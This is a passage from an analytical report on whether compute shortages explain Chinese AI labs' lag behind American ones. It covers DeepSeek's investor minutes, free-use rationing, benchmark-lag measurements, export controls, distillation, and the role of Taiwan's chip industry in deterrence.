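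Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and called the probability "quite high". He pointed out that Chinese companies had quickly copied and then improved on foreign products in manufacturing and electric cars. His first condition was a breakthrough in lithography. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* describes the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical hurdle he named. His second condition was that more Chinese businesses pay for AI. But he said attitudes mattered more than either condition, because too few people in China were willing to try something that nobody had shown to be possible. He said Chinese teams can do well with very few chips once someone else has found a new approach.

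### The minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting

In July 2026, minutes of a four-hour online meeting between DeepSeek founder Liang and investors began to circulate in China. The meeting concerned the company's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. Zhang reported on the minutes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, published by the business news outlet Yicai on 23 July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes by then.

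According to the minutes, Liang told investors the biggest gap with the United States was in resources. He said all differences in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". He mentioned both restrictions on buying chips and China's smaller capital investment in AI.

DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If these were equivalent to H100s, DeepSeek had less than 1% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is available to Chinese companies. If they were equivalent to H20s, which belong to the same series, they would equal about 3,000 H100s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had earlier guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of this generation, well above either figure.

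Liang reportedly said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and that he hoped to cut the lag to three to six months. DeepSeek's V4 report puts the current lag at three to six months, but only on reasoning tests. Liang's estimate is probably longer because it covers a wider range of abilities, though he may also have given investors a gloomier estimate than DeepSeek gave readers of its technical report.

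DeepSeek was also said to have achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of its rivals' compute. In the earlier worked example, a twentyfold gap produces a lag of about 14 months, so the two claims are at least compatible. The one-twentieth figure probably refers to training compute, since SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre alone has more than 50 times as much compute as 20,000 H100s.

The claim is less impressive than it sounds because DeepSeek reached those results later. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for the same results falls sixfold each year, so waiting 12 to 18 months cuts it by a factor of six to 15. DeepSeek's methods would only have to be about 1.4 to 3.3 times as efficient as other labs' methods at the same date to account for the rest.

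Liang also said that the largest current models had about 800 billion active parameters (those used for each token), while China's most advanced models had tens of billions. He called this a tenfold gap. The gap was larger for DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro has 49 billion. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on as much text as V4-Pro would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If DeepSeek's 20,000 chips were equivalent to H100s and ran at 25% of their peak speed, the training would take all of them about a year.

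### How a shortage works inside a lab

A shortage can hurt research more than the total number of chips suggests because, as Lin complained, delivery takes up resources too. For example, if an American lab has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 to serve users, while a Chinese lab has 10,000 and uses 8,000, the American lab has ten times as many chips but 30 times as many left for research. Growing demand for a lab's current model can also slow work on the next one. If demand grows by an eighth at both labs, the Chinese lab's research chips fall from 2,000 to 1,000, while the American lab's fall from 60,000 to 55,000.

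A lab short of chips also has to test ideas on smaller models. Lin said that his team used a 1.8-billion-parameter model for experiments in 2023 because it lacked the compute to run them all on a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model takes about a quarter of the compute for the same amount of text, so the team could run about four times as many tests. But a method may behave differently in a larger model.

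A failed project sets back a lab with few chips more, because it uses up a larger share of them. Suppose an ambitious project has a one in ten chance of success. A lab with enough chips for two such projects a year has a 19% chance of at least one success, while a lab with enough for 20 has an 88% chance. Yao blamed China's preference for safe problems mainly on its culture and business environment, but a shortage of chips would encourage the same caution. Lin saw an advantage in having few chips, because it forces a lab to design its algorithms and computer systems to work well together, while labs with plenty of chips have little reason to do so.

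When an investor asked how DeepSeek divided its resources, Liang said that early exploratory research used very few chips and mostly needed ideas, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of selected answers. DeepSeek's researchers spend about half their time on projects they choose, but only while compute is available, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. A shortage may therefore do little to stop researchers from having ideas but still keep them from testing which ones work in large models.

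### DeepSeek rations free use

On 16 November 2026, DeepSeek's users began to complain about new limits on its free app and website. Some reached a daily quota after less than two hours. DeepSeek also capped each text input at about 40,000 characters and blocked users from continuing long conversations left inactive for more than seven days, or in some cases only 72 hours. In notices to users, DeepSeek blamed "insufficient computing power", according to Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026).

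东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) describes the November limits as DeepSeek's first on ordinary free use. In May, DeepSeek had limited repeated requests and stopped free users from uploading files in its expert mode, but those changes were aimed mainly at people running automated programs through the free service.

Limiting long conversations is an obvious way to save compute, because the model has to process and store more text with every reply. DeepSeek did not at the same time tighten the separate limits for businesses and developers who pay by the token. *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026) cites industry observers who suggest that DeepSeek may have to choose between training models, serving paying customers and offering free chat.

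Use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in the week of 14 September to 59.2 trillion in the week of 9 to 15 November, the most of any model. Some of this work may have run on other companies' chips, because DeepSeek has published the model's weights and anyone can serve it. But DeepSeek's own service was under strain too, with at least five partial failures or disruptions from the start of October, including one on 15 October that lasted five hours.

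The limits began on the day Washington announced its rule on rented chips, so the rule is unlikely to have caused them. They partly reflect DeepSeek's priorities. Liang has little interest in consumer products and told investors that DeepSeek had considered closing them the year before, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek offered no subscription for the app, though some affected users said they would gladly pay. A company trying to maximize consumer revenue would probably have charged users before limiting their use.

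### Tencent and Alibaba after the November rule

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" because companies would have less advanced compute, no matter when they had started to rent or build capacity abroad. He expected Tencent's next models to take longer to train. Alibaba warned the next day that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres outside China, but said it was still assessing the consequences. Chan (2026) reported both statements for the Associated Press in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

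陳 (2026) reports in *騰訊稱新晶片限制不影響雲端收入，或減慢模型訓練* that Tencent did not expect the rule to hurt its cloud revenue much. Training would suffer more than sales, probably because Tencent used its foreign chips mostly for training or because it plans to keep paying customers supplied and let training wait. The second would be the same choice Lin described at Alibaba.

*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate". He said that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, and that these chips were improving quickly. Neither company has said how many chips it stands to lose or how long the delay will be, so their warnings show the direction of the effect but not its size.

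### How far to believe the speakers

Chinese executives have reasons to emphasise the shortage. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who thought the speakers at the January summit were trying to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200. Executives can also blame a shortage when a model disappoints.

Liang was speaking to investors, so he had a reason to present DeepSeek's problems as solvable with money and time. His talk of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 also looks optimistic, since DeepSeek's total revenue for the first seven months was about $70.7 million, according to The Information. He said the government would not give DeepSeek "a single cent", although a state investment fund took part in the round. ChinaTalk suggests he meant to reassure investors that DeepSeek would manage its money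 carefully.

Other statements went against the speakers' interests. Tang said that the gap might be widening just after Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong, when such a remark could have worried new shareholders. Lin acknowledged that speakers at such events are not supposed to be too discouraging, but still put the chance at only 20%. Tencent's warning could help supporters of the controls, because it suggests that the rule works. If Tencent had only wanted Washington to relax the rule, it might have done better to say that the rule made no difference.

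Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, equal to about 8,000 H100e, and that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". That last remark is the most damaging to DeepSeek, and an executive is unlikely to have invented it to impress Washington. It also suggests that the controls had not cut DeepSeek off completely, which weakens Liang's case that restrictions on buying chips hold the company back.

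Liang seems not to have meant the minutes for the public. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round, partly because the online reports frustrated Liang. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but Liang's reaction makes it more likely that at least some of it was genuine.

Liang's other answers do not support his claim that compute explains every gap. He told investors that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on data labelling, which means writing or checking training examples. He blamed the shortage of good data on DeepSeek's limited capital, since skilled labelling costs as much in China as in the United States. In another answer he said the bottleneck was time, not money or chips. The Low Down quotes both answers. He also complained that too many Chinese companies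 were building large models, compared with only about three in the United States, and that this spread resources thinly. Mergers could therefore give the remaining labs more compute each without any new chips.

Chinese companies' actions are better evidence than their leaders' statements. DeepSeek turned away users, and Chinese companies have paid high prices for smuggled servers and ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards. They clearly want many more chips than they have, but this does not settle whether they are limited by the supply of chips or by the money to buy them.

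### Is money the real limit?

Epoch AI estimates that the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined. On average, each American company therefore earns about 30 times as much from AI as each Chinese one. If companies bought chips in proportion to their revenue, a large gap in compute would exist even without export controls.

Liang's view of money seems to have changed since 2024. According to the minutes, he said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new funding on compute. Whether he was right depends on what he counted. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier, one final run on as much text as V4-Pro was trained on would cost about $360 million, or 5% of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek had raised. If final runs make up a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI,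 all the research compute would cost $3.6 billion. With three times as much text, it would cost about $11 billion, well over what DeepSeek had raised.

But how many chips DeepSeek's money can buy depends on how scarce they are in China. At the late-October price of more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, 50 billion yuan would buy at most 67,000 chips, before the cost of buildings and networks. A year earlier, at about a third of the price, it would have bought around 200,000. Some of the apparent lack of capital is therefore due to scarcity raising the price of chips.

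Low revenue does not always prevent a company from raising money. DeepSeek's first funding round was worth about 60 years of revenue at the rate it was earning in early 2026. 冀 cites reports that a second round, completed in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan, about twice as much as the first, and that investors expected most of it to go into computing infrastructure. DeepSeek still began rationing free use a month later. Money clearly could not fix the shortage quickly, though the reason may have been the time it takes to order and install new chips rather than a lack of chips to buy.

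The largest companies have more to spend than start-ups. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, as much as DeepSeek raised in its first funding round. Tencent expects its spending to stay near this year's peak through 2027, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Both companies still say they are short of compute. At its third-quarter rate, Alibaba would spend about $30 billion a year on all capital projects, including buildings, while OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute alone for 2026. Alibaba is therefore short of money compared with OpenAI, though much less so than a start-up such as Zhipu.

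A shortage of chips can also keep revenue low, because a company earns less when it cannot reliably serve its customers and has less to sell when it must delay its next model. But the shortage is not the only reason for the difference in revenue. Yao said American businesses were more willing to pay for AI. Chinese labs have also pushed prices down by competing with one another.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company with enough money could legally rent advanced chips abroad instead of buying from smugglers or waiting for Huawei. A lack of capital therefore probably explains more of the compute gap in those years than Liang's 2024 remark suggests. The new rule requires an American licence for large rentals, so the controls will explain more of the gap if Washington grants few licences.

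## Whether the gap between models follows the gap in computing power

If China's ability to keep up in AI depends mainly on chips, the lag between American and Chinese models should grow as the American compute advantage grows. If it depends more on the spread of methods, the lag should stay close to the time a rival needs to copy a new idea and train a model with it, even if the chip ratio changes. DeepSeek took just over four months to match OpenAI's o1, so on the second view a lag of about four to six months would be normal.

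The expected effect of chips on the lag between American and Chinese models is small. In the earlier worked example, where each side's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, doubling the American compute advantage adds 3.3 months to the lag. Published measurements of the lag can differ by more than that for the same Chinese model.

### Measurements of the lag

By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, Epoch takes the Chinese model with the best score on its Capabilities Index and counts the time since the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag was four months at its shortest and 14 months at its longest, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

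Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

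The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests. It treats models like students taking the same exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates models' capability by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would succeed about 93% of the time.

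The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. CAISI's text says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. This evaluation left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak subjects, so part of the drop from eight months to six may reflect the different tests.

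Lags are much shorter on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open model that set a new record on this index with the earliest closed model that had the same score. V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, compared with nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, scored 44 (Schock, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, 2026). Raschka calculated that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). American companies released stronger models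 in the six weeks after its launch. By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models on the Intelligence Index by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from when researchers measure the lag. Raschka measures it when a model is released, while Epoch AI averages it over every day. If a Chinese lab releases a model every six months, and each one matches the American frontier of three months earlier, the lag is three months on release day and nine months just before the next release. The daily average is six months, so three and six months are both correct measures of the same lag.

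The estimated lag also depends on the definition of "caught up". Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the data can also support a lag of about eight months.

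Other reports give the gap as a percentage of a score. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported 2.7% on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

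These percentages are hard to interpret. If the leading model has a rating of 1,500 on such a leaderboard, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,500 points to every rating would halve the percentage without changing how often people prefer each model. On tests scored from 0 to 100, the problem is that scores bunch together near the top. V4 Pro came within about three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests but was more than 30 points behind on two harder tests of reasoning and programming.

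The tasks in those two harder tests are also not public. *How far behind are open models?* finds open models eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks, but only four to six months behind on nine public ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. CAISI's programming results fit this explanation. V4 Pro was five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the model solved only 42% of PortBench, slightly less than V4 Pro.

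Tuning may not fully explain the difference, because PortBench also requires longer work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that open-weight models were further behind in a long simulated attack on a company network than on narrow cybersecurity tasks. A model can do well on short questions but lose track of a task that takes hundreds of steps.

Kimi K3's standing against American models can depend heavily on the task. In July it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Arena text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading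 American models averaged 76%. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag for a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on a broader set of cybersecurity tests.

The gap is also hard to track over several years with one set of tests, as SemiAnalysis points out. Benchmarks that separated the best models in 2023 are too easy for those of 2026.

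For general ability in mid-2026, CAISI's estimate that Chinese models lag by six to eight months is probably a better guide than the Intelligence Index's estimate of two to three and a half months. CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder suspects it of having a political agenda. But CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and *How far behind are open models?* found the same difference between public and private tests. The shorter estimate is still useful for judging how well a Chinese model handles common tasks.

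### What the chip gap predicts

By Epoch AI's count, the United States has 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so the predicted lag is ln(7.2)/ln(12) ≈ 0.79 years, or about 9.5 months. If DeepSeek has a twentieth of its rivals' compute, as Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors, the predicted lag is 14.5 months. Both figures assume that methods spread instantly.

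The predicted national gap is slightly longer than Epoch AI's average of seven months and CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro. The predicted gap for DeepSeek agrees with Liang's estimate but is almost twice CAISI's. The chip explanation therefore fits the national comparison better than the DeepSeek one, even though a model is built by one lab and depends on that lab's chips.

Even a perfect match would prove little, because the growth rate of 12 was only an illustration. The table shows the predicted lags at other rates.

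| Yearly growth of effective compute | 5.1-fold chip gap (counting chips China rents abroad) | 7.2-fold gap | 20-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times (compute doubles, algorithms triple) | 11 months | 13 months | 20 months |
| 12 times (compute quadruples, algorithms triple) | 8 months | 9.5 months | 14.5 months |
| 30 times (compute grows fivefold, algorithms sixfold) | 6 months | 7 months | 11 months |

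The last row uses the growth in training compute since 2020 and Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, a 7.2-fold compute gap implies a lag equal to Epoch AI's average. But by choosing among these rates and ratios, one could match almost any measured lag. One would also expect a lag of about six or seven months if chips didn't matter and Chinese labs needed that long to copy a method and train a model.

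Changes in the lag over time are more informative, and so far they do not favour a simple chip explanation. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, Epoch AI's longest lag, 14 months, corresponds to an 18-fold gap in effective compute, and its shortest, four months, to a gap of just over twofold. The chip ratio is unlikely to have changed that much. Both Epoch AI's index and the Intelligence Index show the longest lags in 2024, and Chinese models came closer afterwards while Washington tightened the controls. Chinese labs probably caught up partly by learning how to build large language models, which American labs had been doing for longer.

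The recent rise in the American share of compute is too small to test either view. If China's share of new compute stayed at 10% while the American share rose to 78%, the ratio between them rose from 7.2 to 7.8, which would lengthen the lag by less than two weeks.

### What else changes the lag

Distillation can keep the measured lag short even when the gap in chips grows. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities extracted from American models. If so, the lag partly measures how quickly Chinese labs can collect answers from a new American model, and understates how far behind they would be on their own.

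The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. One plausible reason is that the safeguards on public American models block many requests to write attacks, so a lab has fewer such answers to copy. The evidence is thin, since K3 may also have had less training on long technical tasks.

American companies do not release everything they build, and this hides part of their lead because Epoch AI can only rate models with enough public test results. If an American lab uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab releases an equal model four months after that, the public lag is four months but the real lag may be eight. Chinese labs may hold models back too, though any lab short of customers and investors has a strong reason to show its best work.

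Money affects both the chip gap and the model gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term competition between open and closed models as a question of economics more than ability, because companies need revenue from AI to pay for further investment. A company with more customers can buy more chips, hire more researchers, pay for better training data and learn from its users' feedback. The lag could therefore rise and fall with the chip ratio even if chips were not the main cause. And if Chinese companies lack chips because they lack revenue, a close link between chips and models would be poor evidence of what the export controls achieve.

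A change in chip supply also takes months to show up in models, because a lab has to install the chips, run experiments, train the model and test it. Chinese models released in autumn 2026 mostly reflect chips that labs bought or rented earlier in the year, so they could not show the effects of the November rule on rented chips.

### What to look for after November 2026

*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and links this to export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would not by itself show which of these caused it.

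Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so labs can keep training on many rented chips until then and may hurry to finish large runs. Any effect of the licence requirement on released models should therefore appear around the middle of 2027 or later. If the lag grows sharply before then, the limits on distillation are the more likely cause.

Comparing Chinese labs with one another would provide better evidence. All of them face the new defences against distillation, but the November rule should hurt those that rent many chips abroad more than those that own most of theirs. Tencent has already said it expects its models to take longer to train. If chips are the limiting factor, labs like Tencent should fall behind other Chinese labs as well as American ones. If all the Chinese labs slip by about the same amount, the better explanation is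 something they share, such as reduced access to American models' answers.

Which models and abilities suffer would also help distinguish the effects of a chip shortage from those of losing access to American models' answers. A chip shortage should hurt the largest models first and leave small ones mostly unaffected. Losing access should affect models of every size, especially in coding and agent work, where Anthropic says distillers concentrated their requests. The test is imperfect because labs often train small models on the outputs of their own large ones, so a chip shortage could eventually hurt small models too.

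Ending all rentals would raise the American advantage in computing power from about five times to eight on ChinaTalk's estimates, which would add only about two months to the lag. A single strong release could hide a change that small. DeepSeek-V3 came out near the peak of the gap on the Intelligence Index, while *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of R1 less than a month later. Researchers would need to average several releases on the same private tests to detect a two-month change.

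A lasting difference in growth would be easier to see. If American compute keeps quadrupling each year while Chinese compute only doubles, the American advantage will double every year. Chinese effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 12-fold, so each doubling of the American advantage would add about 4.6 months to the lag instead of 3.3. If the lag were still six to eight months at the end of 2028, after two years of such divergence, that would be strong evidence that methods and distillation can make up for missing chips. A lag of well over a year on private tests would support the Chinese lab leaders who blame the chip shortage for their lag.

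Beijing could also provide a test in the other direction by admitting the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If chips are the main limit, the labs that receive them should gain on other Chinese labs within about a year, even if defences against distillation remain.

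## Taiwan's chip factories as a motive for war or restraint

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong came from Taiwan, as do nearly all the chips on which American companies train and run AI. Taiwan is a self-governing island about 100 miles off the Chinese coast, which Beijing claims as its own. A war or blockade there would change American and Chinese chip supplies far more than any export rule. Some analysts think the prospect of losing chips makes China less likely to attack, while others think China could be tempted to attack because the United States might lose more.

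### What Taiwan makes for AI

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's AI chips, AMD's newer ones, the last three generations of Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium 3, according to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*. Six other Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn and Quanta, build more than 90% of the world's AI servers. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints.

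Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence* puts it at 92%, citing research from 2021, while Bloomberg Economics used 62% in a February 2026 report, based on factory capacity in 2024. The figures probably differ partly because the sources define "most advanced" differently, since a looser definition includes more of what Intel and Samsung make. For AI, the higher figure is the better guide because the main American AI chips all depend on TSMC.

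Other factories could not quickly replace Taiwan's output. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls AI chip production "a binding constraint" on new computing power even in peacetime, because chipmakers need years to add capacity. Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot* also points out that governments keep strategic reserves of oil but not of chips.

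### How far Arizona can replace Taiwan

TSMC opened an advanced factory in Arizona in late 2024 and began making 4-nanometre chips there in 2025, including processors for Nvidia. By early 2026, one of its six planned Arizona factories was running, reportedly with high yields, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

Arizona can make some of the same processors as Taiwan, but most of them still have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing before they are finished AI chips. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote that the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

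Washington wants chip production to move to the United States faster than TSMC plans. In January 2026, Taiwanese companies agreed to invest $250 billion in the United States, with another $250 billion in government credit guarantees, and the United States capped its tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15%. The Commerce Department wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain on American soil. But TSMC's chief financial officer said most leading-edge production would stay in Taiwan, where the company is building 11 new factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) adds that shortages of labour and water could slow the work in Arizona.

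Moving production to America would not remove all dependence on China either. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison proposed in 2000 that a "silicon shield" protects Taiwan. He thought the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China cut off the island's exports of computer hardware, so China would not risk an attack. People now also use the phrase for the idea that China's own need for the chips discourages it from attacking.

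Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that the supply chain behind TSMC deters China more than the factories do. An army that captures an oil field can pump the oil, which is why Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War. But if China captured TSMC's factories, it would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States. If TSMC could operate with Taiwanese supplies alone, they say, China would have more reason to invade, because it could take over the world's best chip technology in one move.

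The risk that an attack would leave Taiwan's chip factories unusable is a good reason for China not to attack to gain their use, but a weaker reason not to attack to stop their production. The threat of losing foreign machines is also somewhat weaker now, since ASML already cannot sell China its most advanced ones. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. By that reasoning, export controls could make the factories less of a deterrent even if nothing in Taiwan changed.

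### How export controls could weaken the shield

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that as Washington cuts China off from the best AI chips, China loses less if Taiwan's factories stop, while American AI companies depend on those factories more each year. In their view, if Chinese leaders came to fear that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, an attack on Taiwan could seem to be a way both to bring the island under Chinese control and to stop the flow of chips to American labs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most to Beijing, and treat AI as an additional incentive.

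China was less cut off from TSMC's chips than the argument assumes. By ChinaTalk's estimates, about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies comes from foreign chips that they bought, smuggled or rented abroad, and TSMC made nearly all of these. A war would probably end the smuggling and renting. The November 2026 rule on rented chips strengthens the argument, because Chinese labs have less to lose from a war if they have already lost access to data centres abroad.

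Beijing is also reducing China's reliance on TSMC. It kept out Nvidia's H200 chips, which TSMC makes, after Washington had approved their sale. Chinese regulators are also considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made in foreign factories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The protection Taiwan gets from China's need for its chips would therefore probably weaken somewhat even if the United States relaxed its controls.

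Taiwan's chip factories would give China a motive for war only if its leaders believed that leadership in AI would decide the wider rivalry with the United States and that computing power would decide who led. They would also have to expect a cut-off of Taiwanese chips to hurt the United States more than China, and to think their chance was passing as production moved out of Taiwan.

### Does Beijing think AI and computing power are decisive?

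Chinese leaders clearly consider AI important. The government wants China to lead the world in it by 2030, and in 2022 President Xi Jinping called on the armed forces to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

There is much less evidence that they expect one country to win a decisive advantage soon. China's "AI+" programme, which the government approved in July 2025, concentrates on applying AI in manufacturing, robotics and other industries. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, is close, and suggest that Beijing may be betting that American companies are exaggerating. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) warns that the idea of a race oversimplifies what each country wants. Chinese models also trail American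 ones by only months, which gives Beijing little reason to think it has fallen hopelessly behind, though a sudden jump in American AI could change that.

Many Chinese executives say a shortage of computing power holds them back. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that "nobody will deny that we are facing limited computing power in China". But executives do not decide on war, and the government's refusal of the H200s suggests that it puts self-reliance ahead of getting more computing power quickly. If it expected computing power to settle the competition within a year or two, it would probably have let the chips in.

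### Who would lose more

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. The study, by Daniel Carey, traces chips through input–output tables and models both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

An input–output table, which records how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry, can reveal dependence that does not appear in customs records. The United States imported only about $40 billion of chips in 2024, but roughly 10% of the world's chip production enters the country inside phones, computers, dishwashers and other goods, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from AEI, an American think tank. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) found that American dependence on foreign suppliers in general is also much larger than ordinary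 trade data suggest.

If A is the table of what each industry buys per dollar of its output, everything needed to produce one dollar's worth of final goods is

I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for the final goods themselves, and each further term goes one step back along the supply chain. Suppose chips the carmaker buys directly make up 1% of a car's price, control units make up 10%, and chips account for a fifth of a control unit's cost. The next step back then adds 10% × 20% = 2%, bringing the car's total chip content to 3%. Older tables lumped chips together with other electronics, but newer ones from the OECD, described in *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, list them separately.

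China's exposure is high because, as Rhodium Group notes, it is the world's largest exporter of computers, phones and other information technology. Most of the chips in these goods are not used to train AI models, so a country can be more exposed overall but less exposed in AI.

Suppose that for every $10,000 of national output, China uses $270 worth of vulnerable chips and the United States uses $100. If AI chips account for $10 of the Chinese figure and $50 of the American one, China is 2.7 times as exposed overall but only a fifth as exposed in AI chips. The 2.7 ratio comes from Epoch AI, and the other figures are hypothetical. A Chinese leader who cared only about AI might see an advantage in a cut-off, but one who cared about jobs and exports would see a disaster.

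Bloomberg Economics estimated the effect on GDP in the first year of several kinds of crisis.

| Scenario | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China over Taiwan | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% |
| Full blockade of Taiwan | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% |
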